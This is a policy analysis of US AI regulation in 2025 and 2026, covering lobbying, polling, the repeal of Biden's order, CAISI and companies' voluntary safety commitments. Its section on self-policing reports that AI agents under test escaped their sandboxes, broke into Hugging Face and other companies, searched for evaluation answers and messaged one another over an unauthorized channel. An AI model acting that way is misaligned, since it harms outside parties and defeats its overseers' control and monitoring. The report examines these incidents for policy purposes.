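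Careful drafting can address much of the worry about compliance costs and regulating the wrong targets. Congress could exempt small firms, let an agency update the law's thresholds, and make the law expire unless legislators renew it. One good federal law would also answer complaints about a patchwork of state laws.

The drawbacks of delay and losing ground to China are different, because they apply to any rule that sometimes stops a company from doing what it wants. A law can keep these drawbacks small, but one that never caused them would not be an effective constraint. Supporters of regulation sometimes avoid this difficulty by describing their proposals as both a light burden and strong protection. A disclosure law is a light burden mainly because a company can comply and still release its model.

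On balance, the opponents have a good case against long unilateral halts, detailed technical mandates and licenses for small developers, but a weak case against mandatory testing, security and incident reporting for the few largest developers.

### What the industry's money bought

Politicians also hear these arguments from people who can help or hurt them. OpenAI raised its spending on federal lobbying from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent more than $24 million that year, though its lobbying covered many subjects besides AI.

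Super PACs put much larger sums into the 2026 midterms. These campaign groups can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts the groups by what they wanted.

| Groups | Main backers | Aim | Results in the general election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | One light federal law that overrides state laws | Won mostly in safe seats; lost three competitive races |
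| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Making AI-industry money a political liability | Every candidate they targeted lost |

Groups favoring light regulation had spent $27.9 million on federal races by November 6, less than the $44.4 million spent by safety and populist groups, according to Gage's count. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that another tracker put the total somewhat higher, at $79 million across 68 seats. Anthropic and OpenAI are both part of the AI industry, so the campaign was partly a fight between rival developers and their investors.

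The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's frontier AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

The AI groups then became more cautious. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Their largest spending in those races supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. Estimates of what Leading the Future's network spent on Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million.

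These results are a poor measure of how much the money can affect elections. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so many Republicans would have lost regardless of who supported them. Public First is the clearest example, since it backed candidates of both parties for the same reason but did well with only one party. Leading the Future did better in the primaries, where 25 of its first 28 candidates won, but it mostly chose likely winners, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*.

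A super PAC may gain more from frightening legislators than from winning seats. The cryptocurrency industry pioneered this method in 2024 by spending heavily against its critics, and for a time members of Congress had reason to fear it. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the industry spent more than $64 million in 2026 to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, but he won anyway. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members to be less afraid of the AI industry's money too. That seems right for now, although the super PAC Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

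### What voters want, and how much they care

Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) used neutral wording to ask 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. Sixty-five percent said too little, and only 8% said too much. Even among Republicans, 53% said too little.

Support for AI regulation seems to have grown. In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

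Many people support safety rules in general but might change their minds if the rules had drawbacks, so polls are most useful when they include a drawback in the question. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, according to a summary by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026). Swartz reports that most of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter regulation even when told that the United States might lose its lead to China. His firm, Change Research, works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups, but Gallup's result was similar. Both polls asked about hypothetical tradeoffs, however, and nobody had to give up a job or a useful product.

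Americans are less sure who should regulate AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports little confidence in either party to manage it. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. Democrats probably had the Trump administration in mind, so their doubts don't necessarily mean they would oppose new rules.

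It is less clear how much voters care. Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that just 1% of respondents named AI as what drove their midterm vote, the lowest share for any option (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

Both figures can be right because the questions differed. One asked for the single most important issue, which leaves out anything a voter ranks second or third, while the other let voters choose as many "major" factors as they liked. The subject differed too. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that voters' main worry about data centers was electricity prices. The side opposing data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but someone who votes against a data center because it is noisy and may raise their bills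 has not necessarily thought about whether the government should license frontier models.

A member of Congress who votes against AI safety rules disagrees with most constituents but probably won't lose many votes over it. That makes it easier for donors and lobbyists to influence the vote. A serious accident could quickly make voters care more about AI safety, as the sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters did about drug safety.

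### Divisions within both parties

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). Average scores for the two parties were similar on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They were far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The similar averages hide sharp disagreements about AI within each party.

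Republican technology investors such as Sacks and Andreessen want AI companies to build quickly, while populists such as Hawley distrust them because of their power over workers and families. Hawley's bill with Blumenthal would set up a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems, while House Speaker Mike Johnson, also a Republican, has said Congress should "not smother American innovation". The populists had already shown their strength in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, also voted to remove it.

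Republicans who focus on national security disagree with the investors about chips. In July 2025 the administration decided to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China. Sacks favored keeping Chinese firms dependent on American technology, but John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected that the chips would help China catch up. Security hawks often accept strict export controls but don't want new rules for American developers, so they are only occasional allies of Democrats who want safety legislation.

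Democrats agree more about the need for regulation than about its purpose. Gage distinguishes a safety faction, which fears that advanced AI could be catastrophic, from populists, who think the problem is who controls it. Senator Bernie Sanders wants public ownership as well as regulation, according to The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s*, and so does Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat in November. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts instead worked with a California Republican, Jay Obernolte, on a broad bill for frontier developers.

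Other Democrats accepted help from the industry. Leading the Future has a separate arm to support them, and Guardrails Alliance campaigned against one Democratic congressman, Jimmy Gomez of California. A bill that required safety tests but did nothing about jobs or ownership might satisfy the safety faction, but populists could see it as official approval for companies they want to break up or take over.

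## What did federal deregulation change for AI safety in 2025?

Trump could loosen federal AI policy in 2025 without a vote in Congress because most of it rested on Joe Biden's executive order. He ended the only federal requirement to report the largest training runs. The government continued to test models, but only when developers agreed. How much these changes reduced safety depends on what Biden's order had achieved and might have achieved later.

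### What Biden's order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its main requirement for companies applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make these developers report their training plans, who possessed each model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and how they protected those weights from theft (Federal Register, 2023).

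Companies also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, the reports had to cover biological weapons, software attacks, attempts to influence events and whether a model could copy itself. But during that period the order covered only tests that a company had already run, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could help someone make a pathogen had nothing to report about that risk.

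The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also applied to anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, such a cluster could complete 10^26 operations in about 12 days, though real training runs use only part of it. Officials would therefore have known from the cluster reports who could build a reportable model before anyone began training one. The Commerce Department could update the thresholds itself.

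Biden took the authority for this from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law that lets the president demand reports and inspect records to find out whether American industry can support national defense. The Commerce Department argued that the government needed to know whether these models were reliable and secure because makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software would build them into their products. Anyone who willfully ignores such a demand risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for an AI company, but executives would take the threat of prison seriously.

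The legal argument was plausible but untested. A company could have argued in court that Congress meant the act for studies of industrial capacity, not for permanent safety reporting.

The department sent developers a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before it was required to. That September, it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have had to report any qualifying training run planned for the next six months, then answer the department's questions within 30 days. A developer planning to start a run in August, for example, would have had to disclose it by April 15.

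The department estimated that the rule would cover at most 15 companies, and possibly none, because the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It expected the reports to take the whole industry about 5,000 hours a year, or the work of two or three full-time employees. Omaar (2024) questioned the computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. The department had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

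The order mostly gave instructions to federal agencies. NIST had to write guidelines for testing models, and the Energy Department had to build tools to measure whether AI could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. No part of the order let the government delay or block the release of a model.

### Three orders in January

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, along with 77 other orders and memorandums, according to the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The document's introduction criticized diversity programs, border policy and climate rules, but gave no reason for revoking the AI order. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports from AI developers. It did not change the Defense Production Act, so Trump could have ordered another survey under it the next day.

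Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of the new policy, according to the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Where those changes would take time, agencies had to give companies every exemption the law allowed. Trump also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

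In a December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump described Biden's order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". That description is hard to reconcile with a reporting duty that would have occupied two or three people, though Biden's order also dealt with discrimination, jobs and much else.

Some of Biden's policies survived the review. Executive Order 14179 required new versions of two White House memos on how federal agencies use and buy AI. The new memos had largely the same goals, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

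The third order, issued on January 31, covered regulation in general. An agency that proposed a new rule had to identify at least ten existing rules to repeal, and the savings from those repeals had to cover the new rule's costs. The Federal Register's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) defines "rule" to include guidance documents and policy statements, so an agency could not easily avoid the order by issuing guidance instead.

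### Did the ten-for-one order touch AI?

Executive Order 14192 never mentions AI, but it would have made the unfinished AI reporting rule much harder to complete. Clark (2025) told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* that a significant rule needed ten repeals even if the Biden administration had proposed it. An agency that withdrew such a proposal could count the withdrawal towards the ten repeals it needed for another rule. The Commerce Department therefore had a reason to drop the AI reporting rule even if its staff thought the rule was useful.

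The order exempted national security rules, and there was a good argument that this covered a reporting duty based on a defense law. But Clark's guidance narrowed the exemption by requiring an agency to show that national security was the rule's primary direct benefit. For a binding rule, the White House's regulatory office also had to agree that the agency had good cause to skip the usual public comment. The AI reporting rule had already gone out for comment, so it would not have easily met that condition.

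The government's *Regulatory Reform Report* counts 646 deregulatory actions and five significant new regulations in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The Commerce Department's nine entries cover subjects such as firearms licenses and environmental reviews, and none concerns AI models. The department had no finished AI safety rule to repeal, so the order affected AI mostly by discouraging new rules. Nobody can measure that effect well, because agencies don't publish lists of the rules they decided not to propose. The order gives way to statutes, so it could not stop an agency from writing an AI rule that Congress had required.

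### An export rule that never took effect

A week before Trump took office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which tightened controls on exports of advanced chips. It also introduced controls on the weights of advanced closed models, so developers would have needed a license to send a copy of one to many foreign countries. Companies were due to comply from May 15, 2025.

Shortly before that date, the department told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement. American technology companies and allied governments had objected that the rule could make the country less competitive, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Wiley. The department had difficulty replacing the rule. In March 2026 it withdrew a planned new rule on chip exports, and a former official told Freifeld (2026) that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements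 within the administration.

The objection had some merit, because a rule that annoys allies may push them towards Chinese suppliers. But the controls on model weights were also a security measure, and the department could have kept them while rewriting the rules on chips.

### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

The Biden administration had created the AI Safety Institute inside NIST to study and test advanced models. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The institute had never had regulatory power, though, and had tested models only with the developers' consent.

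CAISI kept that arrangement. Lutnick told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also gave it two tasks that suited the administration's priorities, which were to look for hidden weaknesses in AI systems from rival countries and to help resist foreign regulation of American technology.

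People who wanted strong AI oversight disagreed about how much the Institute's new name mattered. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, thought the name signaled a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition.

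Both had a point, but the testing work supports the first view. The institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and CAISI has since extended them to five developers. Carvao's worry is most justified when it comes to which risks the office studies. Biden's order explicitly covered models that deceive people to escape human control, but Lutnick's list did not mention them. His "such as" leaves room to study loss of control, but an office that concentrates on demonstrable risks will tend to neglect dangers that nobody has demonstrated yet.

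Lutnick also told CAISI both to evaluate American AI and to "enhance" American innovation. This resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest. The conflict does less damage at CAISI because the center doesn't approve anything, but it would be much more serious if Congress gave the center power over releases.

### More testing, but no new duties

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. The plan opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and much of it concerns building data centers and removing rules. It also urges agencies to consider a state's AI regulations when deciding where to spend federal money.

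But the plan also addressed several technical risks. It called for more research into interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and ways to control AI systems. It asked CAISI to work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) lists evaluations and biosecurity among its priorities.

Trump's plan was stricter than Biden's policy in one respect on biosecurity. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen. Biden's order had directed agencies to make federally funded researchers buy from companies that run this check. Trump's plan kept the idea and proposed enforcing it, rather than relying on suppliers' own assurances that they screen orders.

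These proposals were instructions and recommendations to federal agencies, so a developer could decline to share its model with CAISI without breaking any rule. The plan could make the government better at testing the models it received, but it did nothing to ensure that developers would share the most worrying ones.

| Policy | When Biden left office | At the end of 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
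| Reports on large training runs, safety tests and computing clusters | Mandatory; the department had carried out one survey | No federal duty | Ended |
| Government testing of frontier models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers, through CAISI | Continued |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | Two White House memos | New memos with similar goals | Continued |
| Screening of DNA orders | Tied to federal research money | The action plan called for firmer enforcement | Continued, at least as a goal |
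| Quarterly reporting rule | Proposed | Not final | Never completed |
| Export controls on model weights | Due to begin in May 2025 | The department declined to enforce them | Never took effect |
| Mandatory AI safety guidelines for power grids and other vital services | Biden had told officials to work towards them | No such instruction | Never written |

### How much did the country lose?

Defenders of the revocation can fairly reply that Biden's order restrained hardly anyone. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, classes the order as applying mainly to the government rather than to private companies. Agencies had already finished much of the work it assigned, and the revocation did not erase the guidance NIST had published. The reporting duty applied to few companies and gave officials no new power to act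 on what they learned. The duty was also fragile, since the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order.

The timing is the best evidence on the other side. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, two of the three models that Epoch AI's data placed above the threshold, came out in February 2025, just weeks after the duty ended. They were the first publicly released models large enough to trigger it. For most of the time it was in force, the duty had applied mainly to companies' plans.

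If Trump had kept the reporting duty and the quarterly rule had taken effect by April 2025, companies would have faced five reporting deadlines before he signed his own order on frontier models in June 2026. Officials could have compared each new model's results on software attacks with the previous model's, and Mythos might have surprised them less. The reports would also have built up evidence for later rules, as the early limits on lead in gasoline did.

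That assumes officials would have read the reports, but an administration that saw the reporting duty as a barrier might have ignored them. CAISI was also testing some of the same models by agreement, and developers published some of their own results. It is hard to name a model released in 2025 that the reporting duty would have stopped or delayed.

Trump's revocation of Biden's order probably made little difference to the safety of the models that companies released in 2025. It did more harm to the government, which lost experience as well as information that developers would rather not share. Trump could have avoided this loss by keeping the reporting duty, which imposed little burden and rested on national defense grounds, and revoking the rest of the order.

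His administration soon showed interest in getting similar information. The December 2025 order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025), though partly to override state laws. The June 2026 order went further by asking three agencies to design a classified test of models' cyber abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

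The June order is better designed than Biden's in one way. It selects models by what they can do rather than by how much computing power went into them, so a small model with dangerous capabilities could qualify. But participation is voluntary, whereas Biden's order required developers to report. For the 17 months between the revocation of Biden's order and the June order, federal officials had neither arrangement, and their knowledge of new models depended largely on what developers chose to tell them.

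## Do AI companies restrain themselves without binding rules?

Even while Biden's order was in force, the public depended mostly on developers' own caution. Many of these companies' leaders sincerely worry about what they are building, but a careful company can lose business to less careful competitors.

### Why two careful firms might both rush

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, are about to release competing models in a market worth $20 billion in profit. Each can test fully, which takes an extra six months, or rush. If they make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one rushes, it takes $15 billion and leaves $5 billion for the other. But each firm that rushes makes an accident more likely. An accident would frighten customers away from both firms, so every decision to rush costs each firm $2 billion on average.

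| Profit in billions | Birch tests fully | Birch rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Alder tests fully | Alder 10, Birch 10 | Alder 3, Birch 13 |
| Alder rushes | Alder 13, Birch 3 | Alder 6, Birch 6 |

If Birch tests, Alder earns $13 billion by rushing and $10 billion by testing. If Birch rushes, Alder earns $6 billion by rushing and $3 billion by testing. Alder therefore earns more by rushing whatever Birch does, and Birch can reason the same way. Both rush and earn $6 billion each, although each would have earned $10 billion if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

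Now suppose the government fines any firm that rushes. Rushing gains a firm $3 billion whether or not the other firm rushes, so only a fine above that amount makes both firms test. Neither then pays the fine, and each earns $4 billion more than it did without the law. A company can therefore sincerely ask the government to regulate it and still rush until that happens. If the government catches only one offender in four, the fine must exceed $12 billion to have the same effect, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

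The example leaves out several pressures that make firms more careful. A developer with a bad safety record may lose customers, face lawsuits or pay more for insurance, and its best researchers may leave. An Anthropic employee quit over safety days before its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also warned investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If such pressures raised a firm's own cost of rushing from $2 billion to more than $5 billion, Alder and Birch would both test without any law.

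Firms also compete more than once. Suppose that if Alder rushes one release, Birch will rush every release afterward. Rushing would then gain Alder $3 billion once and lose it $4 billion in every later round, so Alder does better to keep testing if each round has at least a 43% chance of being followed by another. But each firm would need to see whether the other was rushing, which is difficult when testing happens in private. Either firm would also stop testing if it expected the winner of this round to stay ahead for good.

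The table leaves out other facts that make the problem worse. There are more than two developers, and some are abroad. The table also includes only the firms' own losses, so a firm that tested enough to protect its profits might still test too little to protect everyone else.

### What companies did with their 2023 promises

In July 2023 the Biden White House persuaded seven AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, which included testing models and protecting them from theft. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. For each indicator, they gave a company a point only if the company itself had published sufficient evidence by the end of 2024.

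The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The companies scored worst on the commitment to protect their model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

A zero meant that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may have done the work without disclosing it. Companies have good reason not to describe their defenses in public, and some signatories mostly don't develop models. The scores also don't measure how much the promises changed what companies did, because a company might have tested its models anyway. The more important finding is that the White House had created no way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders could not tell whether companies were keeping them.

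Newer assessments depend less on what companies choose to publish. In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside an AI developer might go rogue. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants. This was progress, but participation was voluntary, and xAI did not take part.

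### How the safety policies changed

Anthropic had made one of the boldest promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Other companies later adopted similar frameworks, though not necessarily the same promise.

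Anthropic dropped the pledge on February 24, 2026. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) emphasized keeping what had worked and making the company's decisions more transparent. But according to Firstpost, the company gave Business Insider two other reasons, "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This reasoning is close to Alder's about Birch.

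An early supporter of such policies argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. The hope was that governments would treat the policies as a minimum standard for regulation, and that if they didn't, the policies might still be the best protection available. That was a reasonable aim, and California, New York and the EU did build on the policies when they wrote their laws. But some outsiders had understood the pledge to pause as firm. In a discussion of the piece on the forum LessWrong, a commenter recalled Anthropic employees insisting, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy bound the company, though this is only one person's recollection.

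Other developers had already made their promises conditional on what their rivals did. In February 2025 Google added to its framework that its adoption of the precautions might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Two months later OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it said it would announce any such change and keep its own protections stronger. Conditional promises are sensible for a firm in Alder's position, but they mean that one reckless company can give all the others a reason to relax their precautions.

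Companies can revise these policies whenever they like. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revision may be wise when the technology changes so fast, but a legislature or regulator would have to approve a similar change to a law.

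### Tests that reached real companies

The most serious test of self-policing came in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating how well several models could attack computer systems. The models, running as agents, were supposed to be isolated from the internet. They gained access to it, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and searched its systems for answers to the evaluation. They also compromised part of OpenAI's research network.

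OpenAI had missed earlier signs. According to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent had gained forbidden internet access and was using an unauthorized channel where agents left messages for one another. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant the discovery was, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until three days later.

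OpenAI acted quickly once it connected its agents to the breach on July 20, notifying Hugging Face and telling the public on July 21. It called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A full technical report followed on August 26, along with an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

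In its August account, OpenAI admitted that it already had a system for monitoring agents' reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. The version it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore had most of the technology it needed, but no outside rule required the company to use it.

Duball describes a more damaging New York Times report, based on company emails. It found that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the breach, and that executives had pushed for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate checks. OpenAI puts more weight on poor communication between teams. Both explanations may be right, since a company in a hurry is more likely to overlook a warning.

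OpenAI's account mentions no legal duty to disclose any of this. California's act requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents to state officials, generally within 15 days, but it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It is doubtful that the Hugging Face breach qualified. OpenAI also had little chance of keeping its role secret for long after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. A class action under California's computer-fraud law may establish who is liable when agents attack a company without being told to.

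Anthropic searched its own records and disclosed on July 30 that its Claude models had broken into outside systems in three tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a contractor's misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company found a fourth case, from January. It disclosed the fourth case on September 9 and notified everyone affected, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A broader scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

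The January case went unnoticed for about seven months. A duty to disclose incidents would not have revealed it sooner, because Anthropic didn't know about it, but a duty to monitor tests might have.

Meta also confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Four of the leading developers were involved in such breaches within a few months, so the failures are hard to blame on one careless firm. It is also hard to know how many breaches developers have missed or not disclosed.

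### What outside reviewers could see

Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of its own risks in August. It raised its estimate of the danger from misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also admitted that it took 11 months to notice a gap in the filters meant to stop people from using its models for chemical or biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

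Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

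This is uncomfortable support for Anthropic's conclusion, because models are quickly becoming more capable. The review was fairly light. METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it made no redactions.

Later reviews had better access. Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that from October 15, six METR staff could use Anthropic's internal tools almost as freely as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic gave up its veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from AI-automated research was low as of July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

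Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Pip White (2026), who runs Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, declined to provide the full report and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

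There is a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research could intensify the race. But a regulator with the power to demand documents could read the evidence in confidence, whereas the committee had to rely on METR's summary. Even full access to a company's records would not have made up for the lack of settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might undermine human control, a gap that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*.

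### Developers who want to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face breach suggested more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call.

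Amodei's only commitment for Anthropic that did not depend on others was to give outside evaluators continuing access. The next step, common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, would require companies in democratic countries to cooperate. He noted that some forms of cooperation would be legally difficult without government help, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Alder and Birch could therefore break the law by promising each other to test fully. Outside evaluators would help with a different part of their problem by letting each firm know whether the other was keeping its word.

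### What restraint has cost

The best evidence for self-restraint is that companies have given up money and time when no law required it. OpenAI paused a type of training for its newest models after the July breach and still had its largest planned run on hold in late August, at what it called "significant cost". Anthropic kept Mythos from general release and, according to Cotra, reported slowing some training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, credits it with revealing alarming facts that it could have kept quiet (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*).

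Outside review has sometimes changed what a company published. METR (2026) found in May 2026 that part of Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the public version.

Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, has questioned whether Anthropic's behavior matches its warnings. His complaints include its $500 billion of computing deals, its abandoned pause pledge and a since-retracted letter to Congress that played down the Claude break-ins. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei conceded that Anthropic had made some mistakes but pointed to its costly choices, including strict safeguards against biological misuse and support for California's law. He also argued that a responsible company has far more influence on the industry when its models are among the best.

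Amodei may well be right about influence, but the same argument gives every cautious developer a reason to keep up with the fastest one, which limits how much any of them will sacrifice. OpenAI paused after agents attacked its own network, a public and embarrassing failure that made rushing look more harmful to the company itself. Voluntary restraint is likely to be weakest against dangers that have not yet harmed a company.

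### Did deregulation make companies less safe?

The weakness of voluntary commitments predates Trump's return to office. Wang and colleagues' evidence ends in December 2024, when the reporting duty in Biden's order was still in force, and they could confirm only about half of what the average company had promised. Revoking the order did not cancel the 2023 commitments. The order would not have prevented the 2026 breaches anyway, because it did not regulate how companies isolated their internal tests.

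Deregulation probably did some indirect harm. Anthropic cited the lack of regulation as a reason for abandoning its pause pledge, and a company has less reason to hold back when it doesn't expect the law to restrain its rivals soon. But Congress hadn't passed a binding safety law under Biden either, and companies would have faced competitive pressure under any president.

On this evidence, deregulation mostly left an existing weakness in place, and it grew more dangerous as models became more capable. A poorly isolated test of a 2023 chatbot would have endangered almost nobody, but by July 2026 the same kind of lapse was enough for OpenAI's agents to break into another company.

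## Why did the Trump administration begin to restrain AI releases in 2026, and how firm are the restraints?

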